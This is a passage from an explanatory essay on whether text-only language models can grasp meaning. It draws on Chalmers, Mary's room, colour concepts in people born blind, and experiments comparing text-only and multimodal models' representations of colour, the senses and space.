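Still, the main result is hard to explain if text contains only superficial patterns that each model picks up in its own way. Different models seem to find much the same structure, and it is distinctive enough to be matched between models without a single example pair. But everything in the experiment comes from text. Jha and colleagues conjecture that such matching works for networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, which would not cover matching text to photographs.

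Translation has the same limitation. A learner who can convert a Chinese–Chinese dictionary into a French–French one still can't understand either, but a French speaker could use the translation to learn what the Chinese words mean. The Chinese text must therefore have contained a lot of information about meaning, though only a reader who already knows some meanings can use it.

### Inferring a meaning and having one

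Whether a learner could infer meanings from text is a separate question from whether it would then mean anything by its own words. Bender and Koller treat the two together because they define understanding as getting from an expression to the speaker's intent. If O worked out what A intended, O would understand, and there would be little reason to deny that it meant something by its replies. But O is an intelligent animal that can already think about its surroundings.

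Chalmers also assumes a thinker in his reply to the octopus argument. In his account, an interpreter forms a world model, which is a hypothesis that certain things exist and stand in certain relations, and a meaning model, which is a hypothesis that a particular word stands for one of those things. A system that entertains these hypotheses already has thoughts about things and relations. The reply makes the thinker/talker more believable by showing how a mind without sight or hearing might learn a language, but it doesn't explain how a system with no thoughts could get its first ones.

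One could say instead that a trained network doesn't entertain hypotheses and only contains states arranged like the stations on a line. Those states would match the floors of a building equally well, so the match alone wouldn't make them about the railway. Something else would have to, perhaps the fact that the text came from people who used it. Conversely, people can refer to a thing without having inferred much about it. A tourist who shows a guard a note with "City Hall" on it can ask about the station while knowing almost nothing about the railway.

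Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, distinguishes three kinds of grounding, each of which comes in degrees. Roughly, functional grounding concerns the role a state plays inside the system, social grounding concerns the system's place in a community of speakers, and causal grounding concerns the system's connection to the things it describes. He credits language models with a decent degree of functional grounding, a weak degree of social grounding and an indirect form of causal grounding, and concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense. He also argues that critics bear the burden of proof. Since people attribute content to a system's states to explain its behaviour, he thinks critics must explain how a system without content could behave so much like one that has it.

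Ma and Narayanan would reject that step. They think a system can predict language extremely well from statistics alone but needs grounding to have goals or understand causes. The grounding they require is contact with an environment that has stable rules and responds to what the system does. The internet or a computer's file system would qualify, so a program that deletes a file and finds it gone could be grounded without seeing or touching anything.

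The evidence from translation and embeddings therefore counts against Bender and Koller more than against Harnad. They say that form contains too little information to learn meaning, which becomes harder to believe as researchers recover more structure from unpaired text. Harnad already accepts that text carries a great deal of what its authors learned through their senses. He denies that having only the text is enough for a system to understand it, so recovering more structure from text won't change his mind.

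## The meaning of "red" for those who have never seen it

Colour words are a good test of whether text alone is enough for understanding, because nearly everyone expects someone who has never seen red to be missing something. Chalmers agrees, and says the same about *painful* and *loud*. The dispute is over what that person is missing and how much of the concept they can still have.

### Mary in the black-and-white room

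In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour from black-and-white books and television. She knows which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, how they affect a person's eyes and brain, and why the person then says "that's red". One day she leaves the room and sees a tomato for herself.

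Most people think Mary learns something when she first sees red: what it is like to see it. Jackson argued that since she already knew all the physical facts, there must be non-physical facts. He later changed his mind, and philosophers still disagree about whether his conclusion follows. That dispute is about consciousness. For the meaning of "red", it is more useful to ask what Mary could think before she left her black-and-white room.

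Someone who has never seen red could still judge that tomatoes are red, that red is more like orange than like green, and that a painter has mixed the wrong pigments. It would be odd to tell her that she didn't know what she was talking about. But on Chalmers's view, her concept of red is incomplete until she sees it.

Mary also has more relevant experience than Chalmers's thinker/talker, because she has seen black, white and the greys in between. Colour scientists often describe colours by three dimensions, one of which is lightness. Mary knows lightness from experience, while a thinker/talker knows none of the three that way.

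### Having a concept in part

Chalmers thinks that someone who has never seen red can still have part of the concept, either through deference or through mathematical structure.

A thinker/talker can pick up the word "red" from its correspondents and use it knowledgeably in conversation, deferring to them as Burge's patient defers to his doctor about "arthritis". But deference alone gives it little more than the word's reference. Someone who knows only that "puce" is the name of a colour can ask whether a curtain is puce, but doesn't know whether puce is closer to brown or to green.

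The pattern of relations between colours can supply some of the meaning of "red". Orange lies between red and yellow, pink is a pale red, and no shade looks both reddish and greenish. Someone who knew the whole pattern could work out that a colour halfway between red and yellow is closer to red than green is. A pure thinker has nobody to defer to, so it would have to rely on the pattern. It could form the hypothesis that things outside it have properties arranged in this way, but it would not know that anyone calls one of them "red".

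When Mary sees the tomato, she gains what Chalmers calls a full-blown, nonstructural concept of red. He doubts that this concept would let her answer any new questions. If she has ordinary human limits, she may find some questions about colour easier afterwards, but an ideal reasoner could already have worked out the answers in the room.

If Chalmers is right, no written test could reveal that the ideal Mary's concept was incomplete, however hard the questions were. Even the question "What is it like to see red?" wouldn't reveal it, because after leaving the room she still can't put the answer into words that would help anyone inside. This limits what experiments on language models can show, since nearly all of them are written tests.

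### Is the look of red part of its meaning?

Perhaps Mary gains only an experience, and her concept of red stays the same. The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains abilities, such as recognising red by sight and picturing it later, but learns no new fact. Similarly, someone who has read all about bicycles and then learns to ride one gains a skill, but "bicycle" still means the same to her.

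A variation on the story makes this harder to believe. Suppose the first colours Mary sees are on two unlabelled cards, one red and one green. She can look at the red card and wonder, "Is this colour red?" She now has a way of thinking about the colour that she can't yet connect with what she has read about it, so her question is different from wondering whether red is red, which nobody could sensibly do.

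The two ways of thinking also make different thoughts true, because their primary intensions differ. Two scenarios show this. In the first, everything looks as it does to us. In the second, tomatoes give everyone the experience that grass gives us, and grass gives everyone the experience that tomatoes give us, but people still call tomatoes "red". The last column is for the concept Mary forms while looking at the red card.

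| Scenario | *The colour people call "red"* | *The colour that looks like this* |
|---|---|---|
| Everything looks as it does to us. | the colour of tomatoes | the colour of tomatoes |
| Tomatoes and grass have swapped looks. | the colour of tomatoes | the colour of grass |

Since content determines when a thought is true, the look of red affects the thought's content and is not just a feeling that accompanies it. This fits Chalmers's view that colour concepts depend on acquaintance.

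The way red looks may not be part of the meaning of the English word. Suppose a blind woman tells a sighted friend that her new front door is red, but the friend sees that the painter used green. The friend can correct her only if they both mean the same thing by "red". Sighted people's concept of red therefore seems to contain something that a person doesn't need in order to use the word with its ordinary meaning.

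Lake and Murphy could reject this division, because they take a word's meaning to be the concept a speaker has in mind. On their account, a blind person and a sighted person have somewhat different meanings for "red", even though they can talk about the same door. So part of the argument over whether a language model knows what "red" means is about which of these things to call the meaning.

### What people born blind know

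Mary is imaginary, but many real people have never seen a colour. Empiricist philosophers such as Locke doubted that people born blind could have coherent knowledge of colours. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who already knew that colour is a property of physical objects and that only eyes can detect it.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. According to OT's *Elephant or hippo* (2019), the participants heard or read the names of animals, ranked them by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups gave broadly similar answers.

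The two groups also differed in places. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. It also describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But colour played a smaller part in how the blind participants thought about these foods, and they did not use it when sorting them into groups.

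Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, disputed the idea that blind people learn much about animal colours from what sighted people say. A possible reason is that people seldom mention what everyone around them can see. If Ostarek and his colleagues are right, a text-only model faces the same difficulty.

Blind people can also work out things about colour that nobody has told them. In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about invented objects. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* gives two examples, a spiky green gem the size of a hand and a triangular yellow gadget the size of a thumb. Participants judged how likely it was that another object of the same kind would have the same colour, and blind and sighted people made the same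 judgements. No one could have memorised the answers. To answer sensibly, participants had to know something about why things have the colours they do, for instance that a gem's colour depends on what it consists of, while a manufacturer can make a gadget in any colour.

A blueberry is pale inside, but we call it blue. Kim and Bedny, in *Why blueberries are blue*, suggest that people choose a colour word partly by considering how the object is normally viewed and how its colour relates to its function. They predicted that people would develop these intuitions even without visual experience. If they are right, some of what sighted people know about "blue" is not visual.

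The evidence on animals is mixed. In another study, blind and sighted people differed more when judging how similar two animals were, such as a crow and a dove, than when judging two places, such as a swamp and a bay, and they differed most about birds. Yet *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that the brains of people born blind had distinct patterns of activity for living things, in much the same network as in sighted people. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share a lot of knowledge but differ in its details, again most of all for animals.

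People born blind can learn the size and texture of many things by touch, so their knowledge of these properties is little evidence of what language alone can teach. But they can't feel, hear or smell that a tomato is red, so what they know about colour must come from other people's words and their own reasoning. This makes colour the best point of comparison with text-only models, which also have no other way to learn about it.

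### Colour words in early language models

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared how three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, represent colour words with how people see colours. These models, which predate today's chatbots, learned by guessing hidden words in a passage or spotting replaced ones.

To find out which colours the words stand for, Abdou and colleagues used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 coloured chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours on which the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look. The dimensions are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The position of violet is the average position of the chips that people called "violet". Abdou and colleagues calculated this average for each of the 18 most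 common colour words.

They then put each word into 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is violet" and averaged the vectors that a model produced for it. A model's vectors don't have a lightness dimension or a red–green dimension, so one can't compare them directly with positions in CIELAB, but one can compare similarities. For example, violet is closer to purple than to olive in CIELAB, and one can check whether the same is true of the model's vectors.

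The score for this comparison, Kendall's tau, is roughly the share of such questions on which the map and the model agree, minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 if they always agree and about 0 if the model's vectors are unrelated to colour. BERT scored 0.24 at the stage of its processing that matched best, so it agreed with the map about 62% of the time and disagreed about 38%. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours at random, the match was no longer statistically significant.

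So these models had learned a little about how colours look. BERT and the map both placed violet near purple, lavender, pink and orange, and far from olive, black and grey, but the order within these groups didn't consistently match. Simpler methods captured much of this too. FastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counting which words appear within three words of a colour word scored 0.17.

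Abdou and colleagues also tried to predict a chip's position on the map from a model's vectors, fitting a formula to some of the chips and testing it on the rest. The score was the share of the variation in position that the formula explained, minus the share it explained when the chips were assigned random positions. BERT's best score was 0.76, but tau, at 0.24, is a better guide to what the models learned from text, because the chips' vectors already contained information from people's eyesight. Each chip's vector was the average of the vectors of all the words people had used for it, so if half the participants called a chip "blue" and half called it "green", its vector was halfway between the two words. Even arbitrary word vectors would have preserved some of this information, and simple word counts scored at least 0.70 on the same test.

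Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the map less well, presumably because these phrases have little to do with how anything looks. Words used more often to modify nouns, and in more varied contexts, matched better. How often a word appeared in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that models learn colours mainly from such statements.

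Chalmers cites this research for the claim that text gives a model a space of colours "near-isomorphic" to a multimodal model's, or almost identical in structure. Abdou and colleagues instead compared text-only models with human vision, and 62% agreement is far from an identical structure. Their preliminary tests of two models that also took images as input gave similar results, so text-only and multimodal models of the time may have resembled each other more than either resembled people.

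### North, navy blue and rotated worlds

Someone lost in the woods who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. If a companion points east and says it is north, she will conclude that west is south. She is wrong about both directions but understands how they are related. Patel and Pavlick (2022) used this idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* to test what text-only models had learned about directions and colours.

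They represented each direction by a grid of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 at the top, for example, meant north. They gave a model examples of some directions, such as north, east and northeast, and then asked it to name others, such as south and west. For colours, they used the three-number codes by which computers mix red, green and blue light. A model received the names of 63 colours, most from one region, such as shades of red, and then had to name colours outside that region.

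A model could have memorised the answers from tables of colour codes in its training text. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in "rotated" worlds, where every name moved round by the same angle. North might become east, but south was still opposite north. They also tried shuffled worlds, where they assigned the names at random to destroy the relations between them. The table shows the share of correct answers from GPT-3, by far the largest model they tested.

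| Test | True names | Rotated names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, first answer | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Compass directions, any of three answers | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours, first answer | 23% | 21% | 11% |
| Colours, any of three answers | 34% | 36% | 13% |

Patel and Pavlick list an accuracy of 23% for GPT-3's first answers on colours, but in their discussion they put it above 40%. With either number, GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, and much better than in the shuffled worlds. The GPT-2 models, at least a hundred times smaller, mostly stayed close to chance on directions.

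The results for directions are more convincing than those for colours. If the examples don't include south, GPT-3 can choose the right word only by having learned from text that south is opposite north. The colour test was easier to pass without knowing how the colours relate. An answer counted as correct if it contained any part of the right name, so "blue" was accepted for "navy blue". Blue was always one of the examples, and a model could give this answer just by noticing that two codes contained similar numbers. This strategy works equally well after a rotation and fails after a shuffle, so it would produce much the same pattern of results. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for their colour test.

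GPT-3's mistakes were often near misses, such as calling dark red "wine". On average, its answers were 96 units away from the right colour, compared with 175 for a colour name chosen at random. But a model that compares codes would also make near misses.

### How much people smell a flower

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied the senses in general in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two large surveys in which people had rated thousands of English words. One survey asked, for instance, how pleasant a thing is, how exciting, and how easy to imagine. The other asked how much people experience it through each of six senses, and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave the same questions to four language models, and the questions about senses and actions covered about 4,400 words.

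At first the models replied that they had no bodies and couldn't experience anything, so Xu and colleagues asked how much human beings, rather than "you", experience a flower by smelling it. The revised question tests a model's knowledge of human sensory experience, which means a model could answer correctly without having smelled anything.

To score a model on smell, Xu and colleagues ranked the words by the model's ratings and by a person's ratings, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of kinds of rating for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

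| Model | Training data | Seven general ratings | Six senses | Five kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human benchmark for any sense or any kind of action, though both did for some of the general ratings. This is the clearest evidence that models without senses do worse where grounding theorists would expect. Xu and colleagues conclude that a considerable amount of sensory and motor input seems essential for a full human concept. They argue that a person's concept of a flower combines its scent, its look and the feel of its petals, and text may not be able to reproduce that combination.

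The results for taste complicate this conclusion. GPT-3.5 fell 2.79 standard deviations short of the human benchmark, while GPT-4 fell only 0.05 short. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision, so the improvement probably came from something else, such as the model's size or additional text. If so, GPT-3.5's poor result shows only that it hadn't extracted the information about taste from text, not that text lacks it.

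The weak results on actions may also have a simpler explanation, which Xu and colleagues mention. People write less about how they move than about what they see and hear, so a model might do badly because the facts are missing from its training text, not because no text could convey them.

Xu and colleagues collected these ratings in May and June 2023 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They later tested DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4 and still struggled with finer sensory and motor features. Since then, larger models have matched people's ratings of sensory and social features more closely. But when models freely produce words associated with a concept, they still don't draw on such features as people do. A model can evidently rate how much people use their hands with a hammer without drawing on that information whenever hammers come up.

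### A half turn of the colour circle

Suppose a future model agreed perfectly with people about how similar any two colours are. This would prove that it had learned the relations between colours, but those relations can stay the same when the words are assigned to different colours. The table shows an example in which each word on a circle of six colours moves halfway round.

| Word | Usual colour | Colour after a half turn |
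|---|---|---|
| "red" | red | green |
| "orange" | orange | blue |
| "yellow" | yellow | purple |
| "green" | green | red |
| "blue" | blue | orange |
| "purple" | purple | yellow |

"Red" and "orange" normally stand for neighbours on the circle. After the half turn they stand for green and blue, which are also neighbours. The same is true of every other pair, so someone who knew only which colours were neighbours couldn't tell which column was right. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 on rotated worlds of this kind. It could use the names in either arrangement, depending on the examples in its prompt.

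Real colours are less symmetrical than this circle. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid purple, so someone who knew that "yellow" names the lighter of the two could rule out the half turn. With enough such irregularities, perhaps only one arrangement would fit everything people write about colour. Text also connects colours with other things. It links "red", but not "green", with blood, ripe tomatoes and stop signs.

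These connections help to settle which property of objects the word "red" stands for, though the word's history may settle that anyway if externalists are right about borrowed words. The connections don't settle how red looks. Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Two such people would call the same things red and might agree about every similarity, so they could go years without noticing the difference. If matching relations can't show that two sighted people have the same experience, they can't show that a language model has any experience at all.

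A structuralist such as Chalmers can accept this and still find the experiments encouraging. On his view, someone who has never seen red can have only part of the concept, and that part consists largely of the pattern of relations. Patel and Pavlick similarly suggest that if text can supply most of the structure, a few examples may be enough to connect a model's words with the world.

A grounding theorist reads the same results differently, arguing that the pattern is in the text because the people who wrote it could see. GPT-3 did equally well with true and rotated colour names, which suggests that its training on text had not attached the names to anything. Someone who could see also had to supply the examples. On this reading, the model has learned how people use colour words, but its word "red" doesn't yet refer to the colour.

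Mary, looking at her two cards, also knows the pattern but has to ask which card is red, or work it out from something else, such as how light each card is. Once someone tells her, she can start to place other colours. We wouldn't conclude that she had no thoughts about colour before, or that she had only been manipulating symbols. So the need for an example doesn't show that a system lacks thought, or even that it lacks the concept entirely. But we know that Mary thinks because she is a person, while whether GPT-3 thinks is in dispute, and its grasp of the pattern was much worse than hers.

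People born blind raise a similar problem for the claim that a text-only model can't understand "red" because it has never seen red. They haven't seen it either, yet they can explain why a gem keeps its colour and correct a friend who gets the colour of a banana wrong. A grounding theorist can answer that blind people have other senses. Someone who has felt heat and heard a trumpet knows what it is for things to have a sensory quality, and can think of red as another such quality, which people detect with their eyes. A thinker/talker has no such experience. This answer no longer requires someone to have seen red to understand the word, only to have sensed something.

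## The same picture given as an image and as text

Even if a mind could think without senses, senses might make its thinking better. In people they probably do. Chalmers mentions that visual imagery can help with mathematics and that visual memory helps people remember things. In his slides for the 2023 debate, he says that before large language models, one would have expected multimodal systems to think better than text-only ones, but that this was now "not so clear".

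### Equal information in different formats

Multimodal models are obviously better at tasks that involve pictures. It is less obvious whether learning from pictures also improves a model's answers to questions written entirely in words. Chalmers expects it to help only if the pictures contain information that the text-only model lacks. Suppose engineers write out all the image data that a multimodal model receives and give the written version to a text-only model. He argues that the two should then do about equally well on text tasks:

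1. The two models receive the same information.
2. They are similar in size and design, and both are powerful.
3. A powerful model can translate between images and text almost trivially.
4. So the difference in format should make no significant difference to their answers.

Chalmers compares the multimodal model to an ideally rational Mary after she leaves the black-and-white room. Seeing red doesn't let her answer any new questions, though she may answer the old ones faster.

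Speed matters more for a model than for an ideal reasoner, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation. If images take less computation to process than the same pictures given as text, the model has more left for the rest of the problem.

A picture can be put into words as a caption, such as "a black cross on a white background", which leaves out a lot, or as a list of the colour of every pixel, which leaves out nothing but takes more work to interpret. In a picture three pixels wide and three high, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows 010, 111 and 010 form a cross. Written as a single string, they become 010111010, and to find the cross a reader has to work out that each row has three digits and that the second digit belongs directly above the fifth. In a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, with three numbers for each pixel, the numbers for a pixel are 672 places away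 from those for the pixel directly below it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that writing pixel values as text preserves the information but loses the structure that makes images useful.

The models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) can read 4,096 tokens at a time, where a token is a unit of text or image. They divide a picture into up to 1,536 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and use one token for each patch. Written out as numbers in text, a single patch would take at least 3,072 tokens, three quarters of what the models can read at once.

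The third premise is therefore false of these models. Chalmers can reply that his claim is about more powerful models, but this makes the claim hard to test, since one can always blame a text-only model's poor result on a lack of power.

### GPT-4's exam results

Chalmers's main example was GPT-4, which OpenAI tested with and without vision. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam both times. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, it scored 163 with vision and 161 without. The report concludes that vision had "relatively little effect" on most exams. One exception was the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. GPT-4 scored 163 with vision (about the 80th percentile) and 157 without (about the 62nd), according to OpenAI's table, copied in Stephen's Lighthouse's *ChatGPT and Various Exam Results*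 (2023).

These results may be weak evidence about whether learning from pictures improves thinking. The report states that the bar exam contains no images, so the score is the same in all cases. This makes most sense if OpenAI gave one model the exams with and without their pictures, because a separately trained text-only model would be unlikely to get exactly the same score. The comparison would then measure how much seeing a question's pictures helps. But this doesn't easily explain why the verbal GRE scores also differed, at 169 and 165.

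### Training with and without pictures

Researchers can find out what a model gains from pictures by training similar models from scratch with and without them. Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and also gave some of them pictures with accompanying text. The table shows the results for the largest size. The last column is for one of the 16 tests, a text-only test of spatial relations, such as the layout of a maze.

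| Training data | Average of 16 text tests | Spatial questions in text |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 44.77% | 35.95% |
| Text and 25 billion multimodal tokens | 45.50% | 39.28% |
| Text and 50 billion multimodal tokens | 45.21% | 38.04% |
| Text and 75 billion multimodal tokens | 46.03% | 41.43% |

Pictures made little difference to the average score but seem to have helped with the spatial questions. Part of that gain may be due to chance, because the text-only model had scored 40.28% on the same questions shortly before the end of training. Still, Wu and colleagues found that the advantage grew with model size, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

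The spatial result fits Chalmers's view that part of our concept of space comes from perception, and a grounding theorist would expect it too. But it doesn't refute Chalmers's claim about equal information. The text-only model didn't receive the contents of the pictures as text, and the model that did best had 30% more training data. The pictures may have contained facts about space that the text lacked.

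Other controlled comparisons found small effects in both directions. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, either alone or with an equal number of multimodal tokens. Adding video made a model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text, while adding pictures with captions made it slightly worse. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every multimodal model did a little worse than the text-only one. LeCun, a critic in the 2023 debate, is a senior author of the paper, which calls text "a lossy compression of reality". Yet its results give little sign that models need vision to handle text well.

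*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared multimodal models with a text-only model. When all were trained on the same amount of text, the multimodal models scored on average 0.1 points lower at one size and 0.6 points lower at a larger size. With equal computation, the text-only model led by 0.5 to 3.9 points. In that comparison, the multimodal models were trained on about 30% less text because part of their training was used for pictures.

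Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused the harm in their experiment, because captions are written differently from ordinary text. A small-scale experiment in *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) supports this. A model trained on ordinary text scored 75.21 on a grammar test, while a similar model trained on the text used in multimodal training, without the pictures, scored 70.56. The type of text alone made a difference of almost five points. Researchers who don't account for this could mistake an effect of the captions for an effect of the pictures.

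### What text already teaches about pictures

If a model can learn from text much of what pictures would teach it, adding pictures should make little difference. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this models learn from text. They trained language models on text alone, then connected each one to a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. They trained each combined model on about a million captioned pictures and 3.5 million example questions and instructions, more than half of which involved pictures.

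The language models had first been trained on between zero and 100 billion tokens of text. In general, those trained on more text were later better at answering questions about pictures. The type of text mattered too. Han and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a single type of text. The models that later did best on tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial relations had been trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or text about art or food.

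Han and colleagues conclude that text gives a model two abilities that help with vision. The first is general reasoning, which comes mainly from code, mathematics and academic text and keeps improving with more of it. The second is perception, which comes from a broad mixture of text. Descriptions of the visible world are crucial, but a small amount of them provides most of the benefit. Perception also depends more than reasoning on the vision encoder and later training with pictures. This is roughly what we would expect from Chalmers's account of structural concepts, since reasoning transfers well from text and perception less so.

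Han and colleagues warn that a model can sometimes answer questions about a picture by guessing from the wording, so a good score doesn't prove that it used the picture. Tasks without such hints give better evidence. Han and colleagues describe earlier work in which text-only models wrote code that drew scenes. Vision systems trained on these drawings then worked on real photographs.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave a text-only model captions and asked it to imagine seeing what they described. Without this instruction, the model continued a caption about the dish nasi goreng Pattaya with facts about where people eat it. The captions it then represented as most similar included one about a Sri Lankan lizard species and one about a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to "see" the caption, the model described the rice, the omelette and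 the toppings, and the most similar captions were about other foods. Over about a thousand captions, the instruction to "see" made the similarities between the model's representations more like those in a network trained only on images, and an instruction to "hear" made them more like those in a network trained on sounds.

The effect depended on what the model wrote. It shrank when Wang and colleagues removed the sensory words from the model's descriptions, and adding random visual words to captions worsened the match with the image network. The model evidently had relevant visual information from text but didn't use it unless prompted.

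Wang and colleagues also gave a text-only model captions in place of pictures and asked it 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the pictures. It answered 64.78% correctly, and 67.14% when told to imagine seeing the scene. This is close to what Chalmers has in mind, because the model gets a picture's content as text. But the captions came from a small vision model and left out many details. Wang and colleagues had to exclude questions about writing in the pictures, because a model could answer those only by looking.

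### Do different models arrive at the same representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible common explanation for such results. It proposes that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the networks learn from text or images. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of an ideal reality. If the hypothesis is true, the kind of data a model learns from should matter little in the long run.

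To test it, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with vision models.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with larger collections. In one comparison, the two models shared 13.5% of their neighbours in the original collection, where chance would give about 1%. In a collection of 15 million items, they shared only 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision models continued to share at least a third of their neighbours.

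In a small set of pictures, a photograph of a car may have only one other car as a possible neighbour, so both models match it with that car. In a set of millions, the vision model may match it with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently. Longer captions brought the models closer, but only up to around 100 to 250 words, so missing information explains only part of the difference. This counts somewhat against Chalmers's expectation that format hardly matters, although even a long caption contains much less information than a full list of pixels.

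Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is continuing. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer match vision models more closely as they get better at reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues if captions are clean and informative. Both groups agree that a language model and a vision model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

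Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random settings were more alike (0.864 on a common measure) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared patterns in the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that text, images and sound have a common structure but rejects the Platonic explanation of it as implausible metaphysics.

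*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a shared structure by intervening in a model. For each word, the experimenters found the vector that most increased a text-only model's tendency to produce that word. They rotated these vectors to line up with those of a model that also takes images, then added one to the second model's representation of part of a picture. The model then reported a different object in that part of the picture, while its reports of the other parts stayed the same. A vector learned from text can therefore have some of the same effects as a visual one. But the experimenters had to fit the rotation using words they had already matched between the models, much as Patel and Pavlick had to give GPT-3 some colour names before it could supply others. The second model had also learned from text, so the two were not fully independent.

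Chalmers's claim about performance doesn't require the two kinds of model to have the same representations. People can reach the same answer in different ways, and so can networks. Convergence between their representations would explain why the models do equally well, but partial convergence doesn't show that one of them does worse.

### Knowing how to act

Chalmers connects these findings with older objections to AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, drawing on Heidegger, argued in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* that AI systems lacked embodied know-how, the practical skill of dealing with the world. A text-only model, for example, can explain how to ride a bicycle but has never ridden one. Alison Adam later made know-how central to a feminist critique of AI in *Artificial Knowing*.

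Chalmers agrees that a text-only model has at best knowledge *that*, not knowledge *how*. But he says recent work has found it "surprisingly easy" to adapt such a model's representations to control a body, with only brief further training. He infers that the gap between the two kinds of knowledge isn't huge in these systems, and suggests that text may provide much of the background understanding Dreyfus thought they lacked. He names no robot studies in support.

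Whether a robot supports his suggestion depends on what its language model does. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2022 system by Michael Ahn and others as an example of a text-trained model applied to robotics. The language model estimated which of the robot's skills would help with a request, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. Separately trained components estimated whether the robot could carry out the skill and controlled its movements. Dreyfus could accept this result without changing his mind, because the language model had no part in gripping the sponge.

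Better support for Chalmers would require the text-trained network to guide the movements itself. One could then compare how much practice it needed with how much an otherwise identical network not trained on text needed. If the text-trained network needed much less, text would have supplied part of the skill. Han and colleagues made this kind of comparison for vision and found that training on text helped.

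Tong and colleagues studied a related ability, predicting what one will see after moving. They gave a model a view of a scene and an action written as text, and it generated the next view. The model could treat words as actions, but it learned what those actions lead to mostly from general training data, especially video, and needed little data about navigation.

None of this shows that a text-only model has know-how before anyone connects it to a body. Dreyfus can say that the later training, however short, creates the skill. Chalmers can answer that a person who learns to ride a bicycle in an afternoon must already have had most of what riding requires. But that person has spent years walking and keeping her balance, while the model has only been trained on text about these things.

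### Three answers to a puzzle

Multimodal and text-only models both receive strings of binary numbers and produce more of them. An engineer can convert a photograph into text and give it to a text-only model, which, if powerful enough, might process it as well as a multimodal model processes the image. Yet it seems natural to say that the multimodal model could have a sensory concept of red, if it has any concepts at all, and that the text-only model couldn't. Chalmers asks why such a trivial difference in format should matter so much, and considers three answers.

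One answer is that neither model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts. This removes the puzzle and will appeal to anyone who thinks experience requires a living body. Image files are also digital, so a multimodal model may lack the analog representation that some people consider essential to sensing. But the answer is more plausible for experiences than for representations, because a vision model that groups cars by the angle of the photograph is representing how they look, whether or not it experiences anything.

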